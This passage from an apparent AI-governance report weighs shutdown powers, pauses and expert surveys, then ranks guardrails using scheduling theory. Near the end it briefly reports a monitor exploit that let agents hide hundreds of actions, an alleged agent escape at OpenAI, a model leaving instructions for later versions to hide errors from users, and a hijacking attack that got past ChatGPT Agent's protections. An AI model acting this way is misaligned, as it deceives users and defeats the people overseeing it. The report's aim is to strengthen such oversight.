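None of this affects a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. Anyone with the weights and enough skill could remove a remote switch that the developer had built in. Officials could order websites to take down an open-weight model, which would make it harder for new users to find, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it. A thief would be unlikely to admit to having a copy, and many servers are in countries where a Californian order has no force. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that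 models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

Even a successful shutdown may leave damage behind. If an agent has installed malicious software or stolen passwords, the software keeps running and the passwords still work after the model stops. The owners of the affected systems have to clean them separately, so they need to be warned at the time of the shutdown.

A shutdown power works best on models whose weights are private and have not been stolen. An open-weight model can only be stopped effectively before its developer publishes the weights.

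### Limits on emergency powers

Officials who can stop a model in a real emergency can also misuse that power. In October 2026, before California published its proposal, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that many state emergency laws define disasters broadly and give governors sweeping powers. It wants lawmakers to set limits before an AI emergency happens. The law should list the powers officials may use and require an objective finding to trigger them, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's unverified warning should not be enough. A declaration should lapse after a short time, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it, and each renewal should need new evidence.

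Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days without the legislature's approval. Both changes came after governors had used their emergency powers.

The usual objection is that an emergency leaves no time for such procedures. Cato answers that its limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This answer is convincing for a legislative vote two weeks later, but less so for the independent finding, which could take longer than the attack. Lawmakers could let officials act on preliminary evidence and require the finding within a few days.

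California's proposal already includes court review and a requirement to use the least restrictive measure, which partly address Cato's concern. A fixed expiry date would be a firmer limit than a duty to lift the order when the danger passes, because that duty would let officials decide when the danger had passed.

### Fear of regulators and of rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors can. It also says that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now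 look exaggerated.

Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air disputes this because draft legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations for training, about one percent of what current frontier models use. That threshold alone would cover many lesser models, but the framework Anthropic published in June also limited the rules to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would meet neither condition. The worry about officials' power is harder to answer, since the US government has already blocked some models without an agreed standard. A waiting period of fixed length leaves officials less discretion than a power to block individual models.

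The other fear is that rivals will use the waiting period to catch up. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so a 90-day wait delays each generation by 45 days. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, four of these delays would use up a six-month lead.

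AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips. Neither reply removes the risk. The developer may also still sell the new model during a waiting period, and a foreign company could use it for its own research unless the developer detected this and cut off the company's access.

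A company that slows down alone faces the same problem at home. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could mean that each would lose less by slowing down. But an agreement among competitors to slow down may break competition law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told the companies to police themselves without a cartel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

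### Whether these steps are too small

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, pursuing their own goals with people no longer able to stop them. In a 2026 lecture series, he put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, and stresses that any estimate is subjective because there is no model or comparable case to calculate it from. He thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must.

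Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, criticises Amodei's waiting periods as "too fast" and argues that they would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. The calculation above partly supports him, since even a 90-day wait would allow up to four generations a year if research became almost instantaneous. An agency could lengthen the wait before research became that fast, but only if it noticed the acceleration in time.

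Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff and says slowing down is not enough. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that are capable of dominating humans. The first part of this definition would need a precise test, because models already exceed most people at some tasks and fall well short at others.

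Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe otherwise. In September he estimated that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A single waiting period would provide far less time than that.

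thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason for believing that safe development is possible or that Anthropic would recognise in time that it was not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters, because a worldwide pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states but leave the other two. It would also be difficult to enforce. Anthropic itself has said that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American.

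Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He notes that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replies that the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to turn into legal text. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on all five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's commitment by having somebody write the bill the essay describes and ask the company to support it publicly.

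## Criteria for choosing among guardrails

The disputes over pauses show how differently people can weigh the same measure. A company or government that cannot build every guardrail at once has to choose which to build first. The four tests for a guardrail that can be built in months only rule candidates out, so more specific questions are needed to rank those that remain.

### Eight questions to ask of any guardrail

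| Criterion | Question | An answer from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | How much expected harm continues each month without it? | No direct measurement exists. As a rough proxy, Astra with safeguards let through about half as many dangerous biology requests as GPT-5.6 Sol in SecureBio's test |
| Lead time | How many weeks pass between the decision and the day it works? | About a day for OpenAI to remove a shared credential from new workloads, two to three months for network limits across a company |
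| Cost to beneficial use | How much legitimate work does it block or delay? | Astra wrongly blocked 4.7% of legitimate biology requests in the same test |
| Reversibility | How quickly can somebody undo it, and what would remain? | A developer can end a training pause in a day but cannot recover the time |
| Verifiability | What access would an outsider need to catch a violation? | Internal records, for Anthropic's 14-day waiting period |
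| Partial adoption | How much of the benefit remains if only one company adopts it? | Most of it for a closed test network, much less for a waiting period, because rivals can catch up |
| Durability | Will it work on the next model without rebuilding? | A reporting rule will. AISI's Zero Energy test can no longer show which of the strongest models is better |
| Information | What will people know in three months that they don't know now? | How often agents exceed their limits, if developers report incidents and the number of runs they searched |

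Harm prevented matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because it combines two guesses: how often the harm would occur and what share of it the guardrail would stop. An organisation can still estimate a range. Suppose a company expects a serious agent incident every 6 to 24 months, each costing $10 million, and thinks a guardrail would stop half of them. The guardrail would then prevent between about $200,000 and $800,000 of harm a month. Even this wide range is enough to reject a guardrail that costs $2 million a month.

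Reversibility is not always an advantage, since a company can drop a useful guardrail as easily as a mistaken one.

Turning the eight answers into points and adding them up could put a useless measure first, because a short lead time would make up for preventing no harm. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) takes a better approach. It weighs harm reduction, cost and political viability, and uses a search program to find a range of workable policies for people to compare.

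### When two criteria disagree

Tiered access and incident reporting can rank in opposite orders on two criteria. Tiered access prevents more harm at first because it immediately withholds most advanced cybersecurity help from unvetted users, while a reporting rule prevents almost nothing on its first day because reports come after incidents.

Reporting rules are more durable than restrictions on a model because they apply to every later model without change, while a restriction protects very little once open-weight models catch up.

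The choice between tiered access and reporting should depend on whether the dangerous capability is still scarce. If a developer is about to release a model that can do something no open-weight model can, tiered access is more urgent, because the developer can't recover the protection it loses by delaying. If anyone can already download the capability, the staff would be more useful working on reporting.

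An effective measure may also be unlikely to be adopted. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a simulation of AI policymaking, multiplies a measure's effect by its chance of adoption. Voluntary commitments are easy to adopt but weak, while a licence requirement for frontier models would be effective but is unlikely to become law. Bans on deepfakes and scams do well on both counts. Among measures for computing power, requiring suppliers to check who their customers are does best. The paper offers these results for exploring scenarios, not for prediction. Of the eight criteria, lead time covers the chance of adoption, because nobody can state a lead time for a law that may never pass.

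### What experts have ranked highest

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 invited, 51 replied. They rated 50 safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

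| Highest agreement | Mean | Lowest agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other AI companies | 0.4 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1.9 | Avoid jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let other AI companies scrutinise models | 0.7 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.8 | Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
| Red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses) | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

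On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a given practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. Because agreement was so broad, the survey is good evidence of what experts thought a careful company should do, but poor guidance on what to do first. With 51 respondents, the difference between scores of 1.9 and 1.8 is too small to matter. The results are also dated. Notifying a government before deployment was among the least popular ideas in 2023, but three years later the United States had a voluntary review built around it.

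A 2024 survey asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would be effective and technically feasible. At least 91 percent considered the measures feasible. Incident reporting and sharing of security information came first, with 70 to 91 percent calling it effective, depending on the type of risk. For risk assessments before release, the figure was 70 to 86 percent, and for outside audits before release it was 62 to 87 percent. These ranges overlap too much to give a firm ranking.

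Experts are less enthusiastic about turning good practice into law. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 US-based experts in January and February 2025 using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers over several rounds and members can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. Of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, the panel saw most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits were among the least promising. The panel grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most measures as the rounds went on.

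This result conflicts with the earlier surveys less than it seems, because an expert can believe both that audits work and that Congress won't require them. The panel also met before the incidents of summer 2026 and before Illinois passed its law requiring audits from 2028. Experts in a European Delphi study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), were similarly pessimistic, and considered the AI policies they most wanted, such as strong international coordination, among the least likely.

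*Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research areas by importance multiplied by tractability, the likelihood that work on them will succeed. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25, which looks sensible after the failures of 2026, but only nine people rated it. Tests of cyber capability scored 19.1, but only four people rated them.

The largest of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one estimate assuming no additional AI safeguards and another assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

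| Source of catastrophe | No additional safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On average, these experts expect affordable measures to remove about half the danger from these sources. They don't expect this to be enough, since a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks.

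### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys measured the effects of guardrails. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would produce the improvement, and they described "pragmatic" efforts so briefly that each expert may have imagined a different set. Better measurements are scarce. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards uncertain, partly because the field has few shared ways to assess their performance over time.

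After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI came closer to a measurement by comparing agents under test conditions with agents in the setup that ChatGPT customers get. But it changed several things at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

The AI surveys don't report lead times either, although researchers in other fields have asked about them. *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events*, a Delphi study of patient safety, asked its panel how strong an effect each proposal would have and how many months it would take. The panel gave paying more for proven safety practices a score of 2.13, on a scale from 1 (very high effect) to 6 (negative effect). It expected this change to take 24 months to introduce and another 31 months to have an effect. An AI survey in this format would help much more with choosing what to build first than another survey of agreement would.

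Experts' estimates of the harm also vary widely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The experts put the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at one in four, which implies roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031. Saeri's panel gave 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was a million. The panel also counted large harms to things like privacy and democratic norms, which may explain part of the difference.

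Forecasts can go out of date within days. The institute's experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension fell outside the forecast only because Anthropic had already released the models.

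### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers who act early can lock in ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed to harm in the meantime. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues and the International AI Safety Report both call this an evidence dilemma. Amodei cites the related Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

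Carnegie favours laws that produce evidence first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. SB 53 is the main example.

Amodei supported transparency laws but now thinks they are not enough on their own, because the risks have become clear. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need technical approval before they carry passengers. A government agency could test the models, or private organisations could do so under government inspection. Either way, the government could block a release.

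The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On the day of the White House Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Each approach can be wrong in two directions.

| Approach | If the danger is smaller than it looks | If the danger is larger than it looks | What is hard to undo |
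|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that first produce evidence | Some unnecessary paperwork | Harm continues while officials collect reports | A theft or attack in the meantime |
| Mandatory tests with a power to block | Useful products arrive late, including tools for defenders | The tests may miss it | The power itself, once an agency has it |
| Voluntary commitments | Very little | Companies may drop a commitment when it becomes expensive | A theft or attack, possibly with no record of the cause |

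Carnegie's approach imposes little burden if the danger is small, but it depends on the evidence arriving in time. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027, by which time developers will have replaced many of the models it covers. SB 53 also would not have required a report on the Medicare breach, so the law can fail to produce the kind of evidence it was meant to. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since they want California to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

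Amodei's approach works best for cyberattacks, where good tests exist. Loss of control has no agreed test, so a decision to block a model would rest largely on officials' judgement. The power to block models could also outlast the government that created it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey sees a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Amodei would confine the power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. These safeguards would help only while courts and legislatures were strong enough to enforce them.

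Voluntary commitments are the easiest guardrails to correct and to abandon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct, and it called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the institute that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate safety measures. The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so it does not cover the pauses and delays later that year, some of which seem to have lost the companies time. Still, lack of agreement is probably not the main problem. Employees of AI companies supported the practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey more strongly than academics did (a mean of 1.54 against 1.16), but competition puts a company at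 a disadvantage if it follows those practices alone.

How much evidence to demand for a guardrail should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of them means eight million expected deaths. A guardrail that reduced this risk by one-hundredth would save 80,000 lives on average, or 6,400 if progress is slow.

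Delaying a commercial product by a few weeks seems a small sacrifice on either figure. But these estimates are subjective, and a small change in them would alter the answer by thousands of lives. We can't rely on them for a close decision, particularly if the delayed model would have saved lives.

Where the evidence is weak, it is better to consider whether the harm or the guardrail can be reversed. Nobody can recall stolen or published weights, so a developer should protect a new model's weights without waiting for proof that somebody is trying to steal them. A developer also needs little proof to restrict network access during a test, because it can restore access the same day if the restriction proves unnecessary. A government power to block models is harder to withdraw, so it should depend on a test that works or expire unless legislators renew it.

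### False assurance

A weak guardrail can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose a guardrail stops 20 percent of the harm from a company's agents, and the company therefore increases the amount of risky work it gives them by 30 percent. The total harm is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was before. If a guardrail stops a share e of the harm, the total rises once risky use grows by more than e ÷ (1 − e). That threshold is 25 percent for a guardrail that stops 20 percent of the harm, and 100 percent for one that stops half.

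A company may knowingly accept more harm in return for more useful agents, but it has false assurance if it thinks it has become safer. Outside audits can also give false assurance, because readers may mistake a six-week look at one model for an inspection of the whole company. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating what it examined, for how long, and which evidence it could not see. Company safety frameworks need the same caution, because the Future of Life Institute found that they had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

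A quick measure can also become a permanent weak standard. Companies build their procedures around it, and opponents of a stronger rule can argue that a law already covers the problem. Other governments may copy its faults. New York, for example, kept much the same reporting threshold as California.

### Expiry dates, reviews and measures of success

An expiry date forces a decision, because the measure ends unless somebody renews it. Expiry dates suit powers that officials could abuse, such as emergency shutdown orders, but not basic protections, which could disappear through inaction. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, for example, lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. A limit on agents' network access should therefore stay in force until a review finds something better.

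A scheduled review keeps a guardrail in place while somebody checks whether it still works. Every six months is reasonable for most guardrails, but the most capable model may change three or four times between reviews. So a developer should also review a guardrail when it trains a significantly stronger model or has an incident that the guardrail should have prevented. A review triggered this way might have led AISI to reconsider open internet access in its cybersecurity tests sooner.

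An organisation should publish the measure of success it will use to review a guardrail before the guardrail starts. Otherwise, it can choose whichever number looks best afterwards. The number of reported incidents is a bad measure because an organisation can reduce it by searching for incidents less. The time between an incident and its discovery is better, but it leaves out incidents that nobody discovers.

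Developers can estimate how many incidents they miss by planting harmless fake ones in their records without telling the staff who monitor them. If the staff find all 30 planted incidents, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they miss less than about 10 percent of incidents of that kind. If the staff find only 15, the developer's incident reports leave out many incidents.

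## How to decide what to build first

An organisation can rank guardrails by combining two estimates for each one: how much harm it would prevent and how long it would take to build. The method comes from scheduling theory, the mathematics of arranging jobs that compete for the same workers or machines. It leaves out several important criteria, such as how much a guardrail would hinder legitimate work, so people still have to correct the ranking.

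### The rule and its proof

Suppose a company has one team that builds guardrails one at a time. Guardrail j takes pⱼ months to build, and its absence costs wⱼ units of expected harm a month, which is its harm rate. A guardrail prevents nothing until the team finishes it. If the team finishes guardrail j after Cⱼ months, its absence has cost wⱼ × Cⱼ units by then. The total harm is

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ.

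Factories have the same problem when jobs wait for one machine and each job costs money until it is finished. *Various optimizers for single‐stage production* (Smith, 1956) showed that the total cost is lowest when jobs run in descending order of w/p, where w is what a job costs per unit of time until it is finished and p is how long it takes to run. For guardrails, w is the harm per month that the guardrail would prevent and p is the number of months it takes to build, so the team should start with the guardrail that has the highest w/p.

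Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, give a short proof that works by swapping neighbours. Take two guardrails that the team builds one after the other, starting at month t. If it builds guardrail 1 first, the two together cost

w₁(t + p₁) + w₂(t + p₁ + p₂).

If it builds guardrail 2 first, they cost

w₂(t + p₂) + w₁(t + p₁ + p₂).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w₂p₁ − w₁p₂, where w₂p₁ is the harm from making guardrail 2 wait for guardrail 1, and w₁p₂ is the harm from making guardrail 1 wait for guardrail 2. Building guardrail 1 first is therefore better when w₁p₂ is larger than w₂p₁, or equivalently when w₁/p₁ is larger than w₂/p₂.

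The swap doesn't change when any other guardrail is finished, because the pair still takes p₁ + p₂ months. Any order that does not descend by w/p contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total, so that order can't be the best. Guardrails with equal ratios can be built in any order.

Lenstra and Shmoys also state that interrupting one job to work on another never lowers the total. Suppose two guardrails take two months each and have harm rates of 16 and 8. A team that alternates between them finishes both at about month 4, for a total harm of 24 × 4 = 96 units. Finishing the one with the higher harm rate first reduces the total to 16 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 64 units.

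### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the rule works, not how dangerous anything is.

| Guardrail, in the rule's order | Months to build | Harm rate | Harm rate ÷ months | Finished at month | Harm until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network limits | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Access tiers | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Reporting channel | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 21 |
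| Embedded evaluators | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 44 |
| Weight security against states | 12 | 36 | 3 | 17.5 | 630 |
| Total | | | | | 740 |

Starting with the largest harm, as many people would, allows 1,038 units of harm, 40 percent more than the rule's order. The team would begin with weight security and finish nothing for a year, which delays four quicker guardrails. In the first six months, largest-first allows 456 units of harm, compared with 326 under the rule's order.

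Weight security still accounts for 630 of the 740 units. A second team hired to start on it immediately would finish at month 12 and cut the total by almost 200 units, to 542.

The total depends on which guardrail the second team builds first. A common method with several teams is to keep one list and give the next job to whichever team becomes free. Here the second team would build access tiers and reach weight security only at month 2, for a total of 578. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that, if the durations are known, this method's total is never more than about 21 percent above that of the best possible schedule. With only a few guardrails, it is easy to check whether starting the longest one early gives a lower total.

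With one team, weight security moves ahead of embedded evaluators if its harm rate exceeds 48, ahead of the reporting channel if it exceeds 72, and ahead of access tiers only if it exceeds 96 (because 96 ÷ 12 = 8). To choose an order, a company only needs to know which of these thresholds the harm rate exceeds, not the exact rate.

Splitting a long job can help more than changing its place in the order. Suppose two of the twelve months go into basic measures, such as hardware keys and fewer people with access, and these remove 12 of the 36 units. The basic measures then have a ratio of 6, the same as the reporting channel, and the remaining ten months have a ratio of 2.4. Building the basic part straight after the reporting channel lowers the total from 740 to 612 without a second team. This works only if the basic part protects something on its own, as limits on access do, unlike a half-finished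 secure building.

### Wrong estimates and rare catastrophes

Ayalon and Cohen calculated how badly the rule can do when the estimated durations are wrong. If jobs can take up to α times as long as estimated, a single team's total is at most √α times the total it could have achieved by knowing the true durations. For jobs that take up to twice as long as estimated, that is at most 41 percent more. If estimates can be as much as double or as little as half the true durations, α is 4 and the total can be up to twice as large. No other fixed method can guarantee a better result.

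The order depends only on the ratio of harm to time, so the same limit applies to errors in the harm rates. If each estimated harm rate could be three times too high or too low, α is 9 and total harm could be three times the minimum. That guarantee is weak, and estimates of harm rates for AI could easily be off by more than that.

Most errors matter less, because many of them don't change the order. In the example, access tiers stay ahead of the reporting channel unless their harm rate is below 12 or they take longer than about two months and three weeks. Spending a week on a better estimate is worthwhile only if the new estimate could cross one of these thresholds.

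A company with no idea of the harm rates can treat them as equal, and the rule then puts the shortest job first. In the example, this allows 744 or 760 units of harm, depending on which of the two-month jobs goes first. Putting the shortest job first does well here partly because weight security comes last in both orders. It would do badly if the longest job also prevented most of the harm.

For a rare catastrophe, the harm rate is the chance per month multiplied by the damage. Suppose stolen weights could lead to a catastrophe of 100,000 units, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each month. This raises weight security's harm rate by 100 units to 136 and moves it up to second place. If the chance were 1 in 12,500, the harm rate would be only 44, and weight security would stay last. Experts can easily disagree by this much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate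 of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 12.5 times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress.

The rule handles this disagreement by averaging. If the two chances seem equally likely, the harm rate is 90 and weight security comes third, after access tiers. The average is only as reliable as the odds used to calculate it. A company that doesn't want everything else to depend on those odds should give weight security its own staff, which makes the order matter much less.

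### Guardrails that depend on others

A company can't report incidents that its logs never recorded. Suppose logging takes one month to build and prevents 1 unit of harm a month by itself. Its ratio of 1 would put it last, and the reporting channel would have to wait until logging was built.

The solution is to rank logging and the reporting channel as a group. Together they remove 7 units for two months of work, a ratio of 3.5, which places them after embedded evaluators and before weight security. If the evaluators need the logs too, all three form a group with a ratio of 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75. Logging then comes straight after access tiers, followed by the reporting channel and the evaluators, for a total of 793.5 units. Leaving logging until after weight security, where its own ratio would place it, would raise the total to 829.5. It can therefore make sense to build basic infrastructure early,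 even if it prevents little harm directly.

*On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* (Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh, 2016) describes the general version of this method. The team considers only groups that include everything their members depend on, builds the one with the highest combined ratio, and repeats the process with what is left. The resulting order is at most twice as bad as the best one. Finding the best order is hard for large projects with complex dependencies, but five guardrails have only 120 possible orders, and a computer can check them all instantly.

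Fokkink and colleagues also cover jobs that are worth more together than apart. A monitor that detects an escape does limited good if nobody can stop the run, as California alleges happened at OpenAI on September 20. Suppose a monitor and a stop procedure each take a month. The monitor alone prevents 2 units, the stop procedure alone prevents 1, and having both prevents another 9. The pair then has a ratio of 6, the same as the reporting channel, although neither job on its own would rank above weight security.

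If a guardrail depends on something that isn't ready, a temporary substitute can let work begin. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers on SB 53 when the state had not yet released its official reporting system. Companies could use contact details on the state's website in the meantime, and a contact address that somebody checks is enough to start with. The same article notes that the law does not define "discover", the word that triggers the reporting deadline, so companies also had to define it themselves.

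### Harm rates that change

The rule assumes that harm rates stay constant, but they probably rise as models become more capable. Lenstra and Shmoys give a version of the rule for payments that lose value over time, and reversing the sign turns it into a rule for harm that grows. If every harm rate grows continuously at the same rate r a month, the team should build in descending order of

w ÷ (1 − e^(−rp)).

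| All harm rates double every | Order in the example |
|---|---|
| 12 months, or more slowly | Network limits, access tiers, reporting, evaluators, weight security |
| 6 months | Network limits, access tiers, reporting, weight security, evaluators |
| 3 months | Network limits, access tiers, weight security, reporting, evaluators |

The faster harm grows, the earlier long jobs with large harm rates belong in the order, because a late start leaves them unfinished when the harm is much greater. If harm grew fast enough, it would be right to do the jobs in order of harm rate, largest first. In the example, weight security moves ahead of the evaluators once harm doubles in less than about 11 months.

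Different kinds of harm may also grow at different speeds. Rothkopf and Smith (1984), in *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, proved that ranking jobs by one score each works only when the penalty for delay rises steadily or follows certain exponential curves. *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices* shows that recalculating the scores along the way does not make the method work for other kinds of penalty. A company that expects theft to become dangerous faster than misuse should therefore compare whole schedules instead of ranking guardrails by a single score.

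The harm a guardrail prevents each month can fall over time. Tiered access, for example, protects a capability only until an open-weight model matches it, which the AI Security Institute estimates takes 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity. If the benefit ends four months after work starts, access tiers finished at month 2.5 would prevent 16 × 1.5 = 24 units of harm. Building them would delay the three later guardrails by two months, and those guardrails would have prevented 50 × 2 = 100 units in that time. A single team would therefore prevent more harm by skipping access tiers, even if their benefit lasted until month seven and they prevented 72 units.

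Two things could reverse this conclusion. If a second team is already working on weight security, the loss from the delay is only 28 units, and access tiers are worth building for a seven-month gap. The same filters and vetting may also work on later models, so their benefit would last beyond the first gap.

### Guardrails that overlap

You can't tell how well two filters will work together from their separate success rates. Suppose each stops 80 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 20 percent get through and the second filter adds nothing. If each catches everything the other misses, nothing gets through.

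A developer can check whether two filters fail independently by running both on the same attacks. If each filter misses 100 out of 500 attacks and both miss 60 of the same ones, then 12 percent get through, three times the 4 percent expected if the failures were independent.

Overlap between guardrails changes the order because the harm each one prevents depends on what the company has already built. Suppose misuse causes 100 units of harm a month. Each filter takes two months to build, while checking customers' identities takes one month and stops 30 percent of misuse. After the first filter, 20 units remain. A second, independent filter would remove 16 of them, or 8 per month of work, while identity checks would remove about 6 per month of work, so the second filter should come next. But if 12 percent of misuse gets past both filters, the second removes only 8 units, or 4 per month of work,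 and identity checks should come before it.

So the team should recalculate after each guardrail and pick whichever now removes the most harm per month of work. *Scenario Submodular Cover* (2016) cites a proof by Streeter and Golovin that this method leads to at most four times the minimum total harm, provided that building other guardrails first never makes a guardrail more effective. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) notes that four is the best possible guarantee for a basic version of the problem. This is a worst-case limit, and a company with few guardrails to build can again check every order.

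Layers that look different can still fail against the same attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US testing centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an early agent product. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, they got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. Testing each layer separately would have missed this combined attack.

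Monitoring needs particular care because so many other guardrails rely on it. If a monitor misses an action, nobody receives an alert, stops the run or reports the incident. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

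Guardrails can also share a weakness if they rely on what a model writes. UA.News reports an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. A monitor and an outside evaluator that both rely on the model's own account could miss the same problem. Network records and logs outside the model's control are less likely to fail in the same way.

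### Lead times in practice

The table lists the lead times for the guardrails covered so far. Most are based on one or two cases, often at companies with far more staff than usual.

| Guardrail | First useful version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits and short-lived credentials | Days, for one test environment | 2 to 3 months across a company |
| Logs with staff to read alerts | 1 month | 3 months |
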